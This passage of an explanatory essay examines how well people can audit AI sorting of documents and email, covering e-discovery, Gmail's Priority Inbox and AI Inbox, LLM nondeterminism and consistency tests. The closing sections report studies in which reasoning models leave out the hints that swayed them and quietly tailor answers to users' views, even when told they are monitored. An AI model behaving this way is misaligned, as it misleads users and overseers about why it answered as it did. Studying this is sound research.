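Courts can also let one side check the other's decisions about individual documents. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a June 2025 order in litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers. The order allowed Uber to review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had marked relevant and dispute those decisions.

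Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been more cautious about letting AI decide which documents are relevant. In *Gormsen v. Meta*, in December 2025, it neither required nor banned AI review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal found it acceptable as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

Expert witnesses have to disclose the basis of their opinions. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a judge in Connecticut ordered an expert in May 2026 to produce the AI prompts she had used for her report, but that the district court then put the order on hold. On 2 December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads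 are part of the basis of the expert's opinion. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts.

Prompts can show that someone asked the wrong question, for instance by leaving out a key event. They are less useful for reproducing a result, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. They also don't show which documents the model missed, just as the lawyers in 1985 couldn't tell from the search word "accident" which documents they had missed.

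### Medical reviews and the published search string

Medical researchers have put more emphasis on making the search repeatable. A systematic review tries to collect every study relevant to a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, so that its conclusion does not depend on which studies the authors happened to know. Under the PRISMA 2020 statement, a widely used reporting guideline, authors should publish their full search strategy for every database, including any filters and limits.

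A published search string lets another researcher repeat the search, look for a missing synonym, or run it again two years later to find new studies. But the string can miss studies, just as the paralegals' searches missed documents, so researchers also follow references from one paper to another and check that the string finds studies they already know about. They usually accept many irrelevant results to get high recall, whereas the lawyers in 1985 had high precision and low recall.

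PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search engine for medical papers, uses a fixed rule to decide which papers match a search and a model to order them. The model is trained on what earlier users clicked, and its "Best Match" order replaced newest first as the default when the library redesigned the site in 2020. A reviewer who downloads every match still gets the same papers, but a doctor who reads only the first page may see quite different ones.

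AI search tools that choose the papers themselves remove this separation. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses Using Four Case Studies*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, against four completed reviews. Elicit found 39.5% of the included studies on average, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. These recall figures exclude any relevant studies that nobody found. About 42% of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with less than 8% for the original searches, and Elicit also found a few studies that those searches had missed.

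Repeating a search can also give a different set of papers. *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review* (Bernard et al., 2025) reports that the same Elicit search, run three times, returned 246, 169 and 172 results. Later versions may do better on both tests, but these results support using such a tool to supplement a conventional search, not to replace it.

In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, and three similar organisations allowed authors to use AI if it does not compromise the rigour of the review. Authors remain responsible for the result and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments.

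### What an audit of outcomes needs

Sampling lets people check a system they cannot understand. In a lawsuit, the collection stays fixed during the search, so lawyers can sample the same documents the model discarded. Most software doesn't offer these conditions. In a social feed, for example, new posts arrive and the scores change before anyone could finish reading a sample.

Someone also has to decide which documents are relevant, and people disagree. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment in which pairs of assessors judged the same documents. Both assessors in a pair marked relevant only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them did. In a lawsuit, a written demand narrows the question and a judge can settle disputes, but only the user can label the messages in an inbox. They may not know that a message matters until the deadline has passed.

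MSL expected to pay about $5 to review and produce each document, so 299 documents would cost about $1,500 and 2,399 about $12,000. Those sums are small in a large lawsuit but far too much for one person's mail. Blair and Maron's more thorough study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

Finally, someone must have both a reason to check for missing documents and the means to do it. An opponent in a lawsuit has a strong reason, but the LinkedIn plaintiffs had no right to the figures they needed. Medical reviews have no opponent, but journal referees and the next team to update the review can repeat a published search. The owner of an inbox can sample the messages in "Other", but if one lease renewal is among 2,000 messages there, reading 299 at random gives only a 15% chance of finding it.

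## Email sorted by predicted importance

Priority Inbox, which Google launched in 2010, uses a model to pick out important messages in Gmail. Few people would label their own mail to train such a model, so it had to infer importance from what they did with their messages. In 2026 Google added AI Inbox, in which a language model writes a to-do list from the user's messages. Gmail users can still open a list sorted newest first, but each new view gives them less reason to use it.

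### How Priority Inbox scored a message

Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe a model with several hundred features, which are facts about a message that can count for or against it. Most belonged to four groups:

- social features, such as the percentage of a sender's mail that the user reads;
- content features, such as a word in the subject line that has recently gone with the user acting on a message;
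- thread features, such as whether the user started the conversation;
- label features, which draw on the labels the user's own filters apply.

The model predicted whether the user would act on a message within a set time after delivery, for example by opening it, replying or correcting Gmail's classification. The lower limit of this window was less than 24 hours, to give people a chance to react, and the upper limit was several days, to limit how much data Google had to store.

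Google used logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It adds up the weights of the features a message has and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Each feature has a global weight, learned from everyone's mail, and a personal weight, which records how one user differs from everyone else. The global weights are needed because a single user's mail contains too little data to train a good model from scratch.

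The table shows how this might work for the letting agent's message in the invented inbox. The weights are also invented, and a real message would have many more features.

| Feature of the message | Global weight | Personal weight |
|---|---|---|
| User reads less than half of this sender's mail | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Subject contains "lease" | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| User did not start the thread | −0.5 | +0.1 |
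| Total | −1.6 | +0.9 |

The global weights alone give a probability of 17%. Adding the personal weights brings the total to −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 33%. Gmail then compares the total with the user's own threshold. The lease counts as important if that threshold is −1, but not if it is 0.

Google gave each user a separate threshold for marking mail as important because people disagreed about whether a miss was worse than a false alarm. They also wanted very different amounts of mail marked, and Google could not infer the amount from their behaviour. Users could move the threshold only indirectly. If they corrected several messages in the same direction, Gmail shifted it immediately.

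Corrections also changed the weights. The software took the error *e*, the gap between its prediction and what the user did, ignored a small tolerance *ε*, and changed the personal weight of every feature the message had by:

(|*e*| − *ε*) / (number of features present + 1 / 2*C*)

*C* controls how much an error changes the weights, and Google set it higher for a manual correction than for an ordinary open. Suppose *ε* is 0.1, and *C* is 1 for a correction and 0.1 for an open. If the user marks the lease as important, the error is 0.67 and each of the three weights rises by 0.16. If the user only opens the message, each rises by 0.07.

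The correction therefore raises the score of every other message that shares a feature with the lease, including every message in a thread the user did not start. It may also help move the threshold. The user sees only the combined effect, as Norman did with the two dials on his refrigerator. An engineer with the stored weights could list how much each feature contributed to a score, but users did not have them.

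### Twelve misses and eight false alarms

On a control group, the model was right about 80% of the time, give or take five points. Its miss rate (the share of important messages it failed to mark) was three to four times its false-alarm rate (the share of unimportant messages it marked).

Suppose a user gets 100 messages, 30 of which matter, and the model's miss rate is 3.5 times its false-alarm rate. At 80% accuracy, the model makes 20 mistakes. If the false-alarm rate is *r*, the model misses 30 × 3.5*r* important messages and raises 70*r* false alarms, for a total of 175*r* mistakes. Setting this total equal to 20 gives a false-alarm rate of about 11% and a miss rate of 40%.

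| | Marked important | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters to the user | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Does not matter | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The program finds 18 of the 30 important messages, a recall of 60%, which is lower than "80% accurate" suggests. A program that marked nothing would be 70% accurate on the same mail. About one in six of the unmarked messages is important. In the Cerebras lawsuit, by comparison, the parties agreed that at most 3% of the documents they discarded could be relevant. If Google's ratio compared the number of mistakes of each kind instead of the rates, there would be about 16 missed messages and four false alarms.

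However, Aberdeen and colleagues say the accuracy figure understates how well the model works. A message counts as important in that figure if the user acted on it, and people open a lot of mail that they would call interesting but not important. If the user in the example opened seven of the 12 missed messages out of curiosity, only five were real misses.

The measure can also overlook harmful errors. If the user logs in several times that week but never opens the message about the lease, Google's formula treats the message as unimportant and counts the model's prediction as correct. The researchers could not tell how many such messages there were because they had data only on people's behaviour. The 12 misses therefore include some that did the user no harm and omit some of the worst.

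Google attributed the high ratio of misses to the way it adjusted thresholds. Some users may have wanted a short list of important mail. But because false alarms are easier to notice than misses, most corrections may have removed unimportant mail from the top, which would have raised thresholds and caused more misses.

The researchers also had 160,000 messages whose importance users had marked by hand. The global model got 45% of these wrong. Personal weights cut the error rate to 38%, and personal thresholds cut it further to 31%. These rates are high because people mostly mark a message when the model has made a mistake, so they are a poor guide to ordinary mail. The drop in errors is better evidence that personalisation helped. Personalisation also meant that two people could get the same message and have it classified differently, so neither could check their inbox against the other's.

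About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, a saving of less than four minutes a day for someone who reads mail for an hour. The employees also spent 13% less time on unimportant mail and were more confident about archiving or deleting messages in bulk. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reports a 15% saving in total reading time among Gmail users in general. Neither account mentions random assignment, so Priority Inbox users may already have read their mail differently. Some of the time saved may also come from skipping messages that people should have read.

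### Learning from what people open

The model affected the behaviour it learned from. People are more likely to open a message marked as important or shown near the top of the screen, and the software then counts each open as evidence that its prediction was right.

Suppose the user has opened three of the agent's last five messages, or 60%. The model ranks the next five low for some other reason, and the user notices and opens only one. The user has now opened four of ten, or 40%, which is low enough to trigger the first feature in the table above and subtract 1.3 from the score of every message the agent sends. The agent's messages are as important as before, but the low ranking has reduced the open rate that the model uses to predict their importance.

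Aberdeen and colleagues found that the model was 2% or 3% more accurate for active users of Priority Inbox than for the control group. They attributed the difference to "presentation bias", meaning that the display influenced which emails people opened. A company that judged the model by its accuracy for active users could mistake the display's influence on them for better predictions.

The feedback loop won't necessarily keep reinforcing itself, because a user who searches for the agent's name or scrolls through the full list will open some low-ranked messages, and the model learns from those too. It gets less of this independent evidence as people use the other views less.

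### A reason next to the message

Users soon asked why Gmail considered certain messages important. From 6 December 2010, they could hover over the marker next to a message and read a short explanation. Takacsi-Nagy gives two examples: "Important because you marked it as important" and "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation."

The first explanation is close to a transparent rule, because the user can remember making the correction and can undo it. The second refers to a whole group of features, and "mainly" means that any of the others may also have contributed. The user can't tell from it which person raised the score, or whether the message would still be important without them.

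A vague reason can still help with a false alarm. A user who reads that a circular was ranked at the top because of the people in the conversation knows to suspect the sender, not the subject line. The notes were less useful when the model missed an important message. Both of Google's examples explain why a message is important, and a user who wants to know why the lease isn't marked important has to find it first. In the same update, Google made the model respond faster to corrections because users had complained that it learned too slowly.

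### AI Inbox

Google announced AI Inbox on 8 January 2026 and first gave it to a group of testers (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). It then opened a trial version to subscribers to its most expensive AI plan, at $249.99 a month. In May it extended access to cheaper plans and added draft replies and links to relevant files (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). On 15 October it began rolling AI Inbox out to paying business customers (Digital Matters, 2026, *Gmail AI Inbox and Gmail Live Reach Workspace*). Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that AI Inbox was still available only in English and in the US, and that people with personal accounts needed a paid AI plan.

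Unlike Priority Inbox, which sorted messages, AI Inbox rewrites them. One section lists things to do, such as paying a bill by a certain date. The other summarises topics, such as a trip, whose details may be spread over several conversations. The user may read the summary without opening the messages.

Google has published less about how AI Inbox decides what to include than it did about Priority Inbox. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives three examples of the signals AI Inbox uses to identify the people who matter to a user: whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts, and what relationships the model can infer from message content.

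A letting agent who writes once a year would probably fail the first two tests. But a language model can also identify from the message that the lease needs a signature by Friday, and Google says bills and appointments should rise to the top. The 2010 model relied heavily on past behaviour, so it would have had little basis for prioritising an email from a sender the user usually ignored.

In Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), a reviewer describes a message from his apartment complex with the subject "A new post has been added to the wall". He got dozens like it every month and would have ignored this one, but AI Inbox found a warning about unauthorised parking in the text. Sorting by newest first or filtering on the subject line would not have separated it from the others.

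The same reviewer found the lists inconsistent. Some days they looked bare, and sometimes he and his partner got the same email but AI Inbox highlighted it for only one of them. The message may have mattered more to that person, but neither could tell whether that was the reason. He advised using AI Inbox as a safety net and not relying on it for important dates.

Some of the gaps in AI Inbox come from fixed rules. According to Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, current in June 2026, the feature draws only on messages in Gmail's Primary tab, so it can't list one that Gmail has sorted into Promotions. It also doesn't support attachments or encrypted mail. If a letting agent writes "please see attached" and puts a Friday deadline in a PDF, the model may have nothing to list. Users can learn these rules and check the excluded mail themselves, but they can't do the same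 for a message that the model read and left out.

An empty list is also ambiguous. It may mean that nothing needs doing or that the model has missed something. According to the help page, the first items can take up to seven days to appear, the information can be out of date, and AI Inbox may look empty if the user has not sent or received mail recently.

### The views and controls that remain

Gmail keeps its ordinary newest-first inbox alongside AI Inbox. On the web, as Li notes in *Gmail rolling out AI Inbox beta for AI Ultra subscribers*, AI Inbox appears above "Inbox" in the side panel. Users can hide it with a checkbox or disable it by turning off Gmail's smart features. Digital Matters reports that business administrators cannot control AI Inbox, so each employee has to decide whether to use it.

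Keyword search is also still available. The Next Web (2026) suggests that Google learned from Google Photos, where it added a switch back to the old version in March after complaints that the AI search was inaccurate. Keyword search would find the lease in seconds, but only if the user thought to look for it.

In AI Inbox, users can open the email behind each listed item, mark a task as done, remove it or rate it. In *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, says that Google tests its AI features heavily on sets of examples and, for some features, provides citations so users can check the source. A user who opens the original email can see that a bill is due on the 12th and not the 21st, but the list has no link to a bill it leaves out.

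Clicking "Mark all as read" under a topic in Gmail also marks all the emails behind it as read in the ordinary inbox, which makes that inbox less useful as a check. People often use bold, unread messages to see what they have not dealt with. Someone who reads a one-line summary and clicks the button loses that signal for messages they have never opened.

The latest change may have a similar effect. *Gmail AI Inbox Bundles Newsletters for One-Click Archiving* (Touil, 4 December 2026) reports that AI Inbox now groups newsletters and promotions for business users, who can archive a whole group with one click. That will save time if the groups are right. But if a group includes the letting agent's message because it looks like marketing, archiving the group also removes the message from the ordinary inbox, though a search will still find it.

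Google's January and May announcements and its help page give no miss rate for AI Inbox, but its engineers did publish the accuracy of the 2010 model. They acknowledged that it missed important messages more often than it promoted unimportant ones.

### Handing the inbox to assistants

Some people have gone further and stopped looking at their inboxes. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes handing his to three AI assistants: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet. He had kept his inbox empty for years, mostly by "snoozing" messages, which hides them until later. He thought he was probably spending more time managing email than answering it.

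Each assistant sends him a morning summary of the news and his most important mail. He also had Muse build a constantly updated page that lists the messages he needs to answer, with deadlines and links. It also tracks replies he is waiting for, though he didn't ask it to. He currently finds Duet the most useful, and thinks Google's own assistant is worse at the job even though Google runs Gmail.

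At first he didn't trust the assistants and checked his inbox as well. After a few months he was comfortable no longer checking it, because the assistants were good at separating important messages from unimportant ones. The title of his piece is the excuse he expects to hear more often, that the agent didn't flag the message.

His account is a good case for delegation. The fair comparison is with his old habit of putting off messages every day without answering them. Even if an assistant overlooks a few, he may still answer more of the important ones than he did before. He also sensibly began by reading both the inbox and the summaries, so at that stage he could see what the assistants had left out.

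Now he would usually learn of a miss only if the sender wrote again or something went wrong. This may be automation complacency, or he may have decided that a few misses were less trouble than checking. We can't tell which, because he doesn't report how many messages the assistants missed during or after the trial. He also writes about technology for a living and enjoys testing these products, so his experience may not apply to someone who would lose a flat by missing one email. Some of the harm also falls on people who write to him and never hear back.

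Siegler won't let the assistants write his replies because he wants to know what they say in his name and finds reviewing their drafts tedious. Yet a draft is easier to check than triage, since every word is on the screen. Triage feels like less work partly because the user has nothing to review when the assistant leaves a message out.

The arithmetic from the legal samples gives a rough idea of how long to keep checking. If an assistant flags all of the first 299 important messages, the user can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of messages like those. At five important messages a day, that check takes two months. The result covers only the kinds of mail that arrived during the trial, which may not include yearly messages such as a lease renewal.

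Someone with several assistants could also compare their lists to estimate how many important messages they all missed. Suppose one assistant flags 20 important messages and another flags 18, with 15 on both lists. The second has found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all important mail, its 18 messages imply a total of 24. The two lists together contain 23 different messages, so one important message is probably missing from both. This method works only if the assistants make their mistakes independently. Language models may well overlook the same kinds of message, in which case the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

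## Testing language models as sorters

You can check an AI inbox by running it twice on the same mail and comparing the lists, or by asking why it put a message where it did. If the inbox were sorted by date, the lists would match and the rule would explain each message's position. Researchers have tried both checks on language models, mostly with tasks that resemble sorting mail, such as ranking search results, scoring answers and deciding which patients a doctor should see first.

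### Sampling and batching

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request always produces the same answer.

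Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

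The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

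Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change slowed the software, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

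Users of ordinary chat apps see far more variation. Search Engine Land reports a study by Rand Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts asking for brands or products nearly 3,000 times across ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The chance of getting the same list twice was under 1 in 100. According to MediaPost, some answers contained two or three recommendations and others ten or more. The study doesn't separate random sampling from other causes, such as changing web results, and a request for recommendations has many good answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* notes that O'Donnell works for a company that tracks AI recommendations.

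### The order of the items

If a model scores several items in one request, an item's score can depend on its place in the list. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, measured this on 18 collections of documents, including two from a legal search company. For each query they took 100 candidate passages, shuffled them ten times, and had models score them in groups of 20. The software kept every passage that scored above a cutoff. To measure how much the sets kept under two different orders overlapped, the researchers divided the number of passages in both sets by the number in either.

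For GPT-5.4 this overlap averaged 0.707, which means that if the software kept ten passages each time, about eight would be the same. For a small Qwen model with no special training, the overlap was 0.439, or about six in ten. Five trained versions of the same model ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 but scored almost equally on a standard measure of ranking quality, so someone using that measure to choose between them would not have noticed the difference.

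Averaging the untrained model's scores over ten different orders raised its overlap to 0.707, but took ten times the computation. Frohmann and colleagues got 0.835 from a single order by training the model with a penalty for scoring the same passage differently when its position changed. A designer can remove the order effect by sending each passage in a separate request, but the model then can't compare the candidates.

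The software's rule for breaking ties can make results depend more on the order in which candidates arrive. GPT-5.4 gave equal scores to nearly half the pairs of candidates, so the software needed such a rule. In one task, another model answered questions using the five passages that scored highest. Its answers differed between two arrival orders 9.4% of the time when the tie-break ignored arrival order, and 20% of the time when the software left tied passages in the order they arrived.

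### The wording of the request

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models give the same scores when instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. In one version, the models judged whether a response was "understandable", and in another, whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models scored answers, dialogues and summaries under five wordings each. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

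Agreement was 0.89 when the wording stayed the same and the temperature was close to 0. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the study's detailed results, though the accompanying text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80.

The models were most consistent when they judged whether a text supported an answer (0.69) and much less consistent when they rated open-ended answers (0.28). A model would therefore probably sort an inbox more consistently by whether messages contain a deadline than by whether they matter.

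Sampling had about as much effect as rewording the instructions. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between runs with identical instructions was only 0.39. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test built for the same problem, warns that a simple count of disagreements after rewording also includes those caused by the model's own randomness.

Other results vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), new wording reversed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases, a very small sample. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports more stability. When models judged online posts about personal conflicts and unpopular opinions, four of five wordings usually led to the same verdict. But that measure doesn't account for chance agreement, and if there are only two possible verdicts, at least three of the five must match. The five models in the kappa study are also older than today's leading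 ones, which may be less sensitive to wording.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A program can avoid long lists by asking the model to compare two items at a time. Each comparison is simpler, but the answers may not fit together. Suppose a model compares three messages from the invented inbox:

- It puts the lease above the manager's slides, because the lease has a legal deadline.
- It puts the slides above the staff photo circular, because the manager matters more than head office.
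- It puts the circular above the lease, because the circular's subject line contains "action required".

Each choice has a plausible reason, but no order is consistent with all three. For example, putting the lease first and the circular last contradicts the third choice.

The program still has to put one message at the top. Suppose it compares two messages and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with the lease and the slides, the lease wins but then loses to the circular, which ends up on top. If it starts with the slides and the circular, the lease ends up on top. If it starts with the circular and the lease, the slides do. The top message therefore depends on which pair the program compares first, even if the model answers each comparison the same way every time.

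A program can count these cycles without knowing the right order. If there are *n* items and item *i* wins *sᵢ* of its comparisons, the number of groups of three that form a cycle is:

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 6 − the sum of *sᵢ*(*sᵢ* − 1) / 2 over all items

In the example, each message wins once, so the count is 1 − 0 = 1. If the lease had beaten both others and the slides had beaten the circular, the wins would be 2, 1 and 0, and the count would be 1 − 1 = 0. A judge who flipped a coin for every comparison would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three.

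In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used this count to test three small models on records of homeless people waiting for housing and of patients arriving at an emergency department. They also ran each ranking twice and compared the results. A Llama model produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. A Qwen model's rankings were the most similar between runs on all four, but it produced the most cycles on three of them. Which model was most consistent therefore depended on which kind of consistency was measured.

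The two runs used different random selections of pairs, so part of the difference between their results came from comparing only some of the pairs. The models were also far smaller than those in commercial products. A cycle means that a person's place in the housing queue depends partly on how the software settles contradictions, which has nothing to do with their needs.

### Changes to the model itself

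Repeating a test is only meaningful if the model hasn't changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recording the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate around an average. A sudden shift suggests the provider has changed the model or the system that runs it.

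Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or just under one per service per year. None were at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose parameters are public, which users might expect to stay fixed. The researchers wrote to some of the providers, and none confirmed a particular change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

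*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the link between a published evaluation and the system people use. Likewise, if a user tests an email assistant in March, the results may no longer apply in June, even if the assistant's name and screen look the same.

### One right answer and sixteen

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether it is right every time. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout. To pass a group on the strict measure, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total.

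The last column of this table shows what the strict score would be if every try had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

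GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than seven points apart on a single try and more than 29 points apart on the strict measure. All four models did much better than they would have if their tries had been independent. Their errors were concentrated on particular questions, so a model that answered a question correctly once would usually do so again.

Users would find it hard to tell which questions those were. Among the 12 best models, in most groups of four questions where a model failed at all, it failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time, so someone who tried only those three would have no warning about the fourth.

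These scores don't measure how often a model would misplace an email, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting the original question in each group right 90.8% of the time.

### Repeatable and still hard to predict

A provider could remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to 0, stopping batch size from affecting the calculations, fixing the wording and the order of the messages, and keeping the same model version. The same inbox would then produce the same list every time.

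This would help an auditor, who could replay Monday's run and change one thing at a time. If the auditor deleted "action required" from the circular's subject line and the circular dropped down the list, the auditor would know that those words had affected its position. If the order also varied randomly, the auditor would have to run both versions many times to be sure.

The user still couldn't tell beforehand where a new message would go. Nobody can work through a language model's calculations by hand, and the wording experiments show that requests with the same meaning can produce different results even at a temperature close to 0. Frohmann and colleagues found that a passage's score depends on which other passages are in the same request, so a new message from the shoe shop could change where the lease is placed.

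A repeatable system also repeats its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Removing randomness would not fix the consistent errors, and the model would get each of the other questions either always right or always wrong. If a repeatable system puts the lease under "Other", a second run will put it there again, and the user may take the agreement as confirmation. When the results vary, the user at least has a reason to open a message that appears in one list but not the other.

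### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Language models readily give reasons for their output. Reasoning models do this without being asked, by writing out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

They often test faithfulness by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
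2. They ask again, adding something that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C.
3. They pick out the cases where the answer changes to match the cue.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

In the invented inbox, a tester could add "urgent" to the subject line of the shoe sale. If the sale moved to the top and the model explained that the user often buys shoes, the explanation would have left out the word that made the difference. The tester would need to run the sort several times with and without the word, because the sale might also have moved by chance.

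*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind on reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. The paper also describes a later experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a second language model that had read all the reasoning.

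There is some evidence that reasoning models do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that do not write out their reasoning, though it used only one type of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, for instance by asking a question and its reverse. A model might answer yes when asked if the lease is more urgent than the slides, and yes again when asked if the slides are more urgent than the lease, giving a different argument each time. Reasoning models generally did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

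Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a situation much closer to an email assistant's. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of what the user believed. The same text appeared either in the user's own message or in a tool's output, as if the model had looked up the user's email or notes. The researchers also compared a plain summary of the user's views with raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

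They then measured how often the models stated in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the user's views. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also did so less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material.

Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's views, depending on the condition. Suppose half of all answers match, and the reasoning mentions the tailoring in 60% of those. Then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or one answer in five, matches the user's views with no mention of tailoring. Some of those answers might have been the same without the cue, although the researchers excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without it.

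Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Telling them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but in some cases only because they became less open about information in the user's message. The exact rates depend on which language model judged the reasoning. A second judge gave higher rates for every model, but its results confirmed the main findings.

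An email assistant gets nearly all its information about the user through tools, mostly as raw messages. The models disclosed least under these conditions.

### When an explanation helps

A reason can be a poor account of how the model reached its ranking and still be useful, if it directs the user to something they can check. Here are three explanations that could appear next to the lease:

| Explanation | What the user can check | Time needed |
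|---|---|---|
| "This looks important to you" | Nothing | – |
| "You usually act on mail from this sender" | Years of earlier messages | Several minutes |
| "Asks you to sign by Friday", with a link to the sentence | The sentence | A few seconds |

The first explanation only restates the ranking, but it may still make the ranking seem thought out, just as many people saw a purpose in the random toolbar. The second could be true without being the reason for the ranking, and few users will spend several minutes checking whether it was. Checking 30 messages at two minutes each would take an hour, which the user could have spent reading the mail.

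The third explanation can be unfaithful without doing much harm. The model may really have ranked the message highly because it resembled others the user had opened. But the user can see that the agent wants a signature by Friday, which is enough to decide what to do, and can catch a wrong date by reading the linked sentence.

Written reasoning can expose mistakes in the same way. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made mistakes while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer, an error that a reader who followed the steps would have caught.

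A model's reasoning helps a checker less when it omits what influenced the answer. Gema and colleagues had two other language models check whether answers had been tailored to the user, with and without the reasoning. For the newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the reasoning made a detectable difference only when the user's views were in the user's message. For GPT-4o-mini, it helped whether or not they were. People may respond differently from these models, though explanations brought no improvement in the study Woods cites.

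Expressions of doubt are an uneven guide too. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user can't tell from these figures how much weight to give a hedge.

Most explanations, like Gmail's importance notes, accompany messages the user can already see. To help the user find a message the model missed, an explanation has to include a claim about the messages that are not on the screen. That claim has to be more specific than "Nothing else needs your attention," which is too vague to check. A user could test "No other message mentions a deadline this week" with an ordinary keyword search, and a search for "Friday" would turn up the lease.

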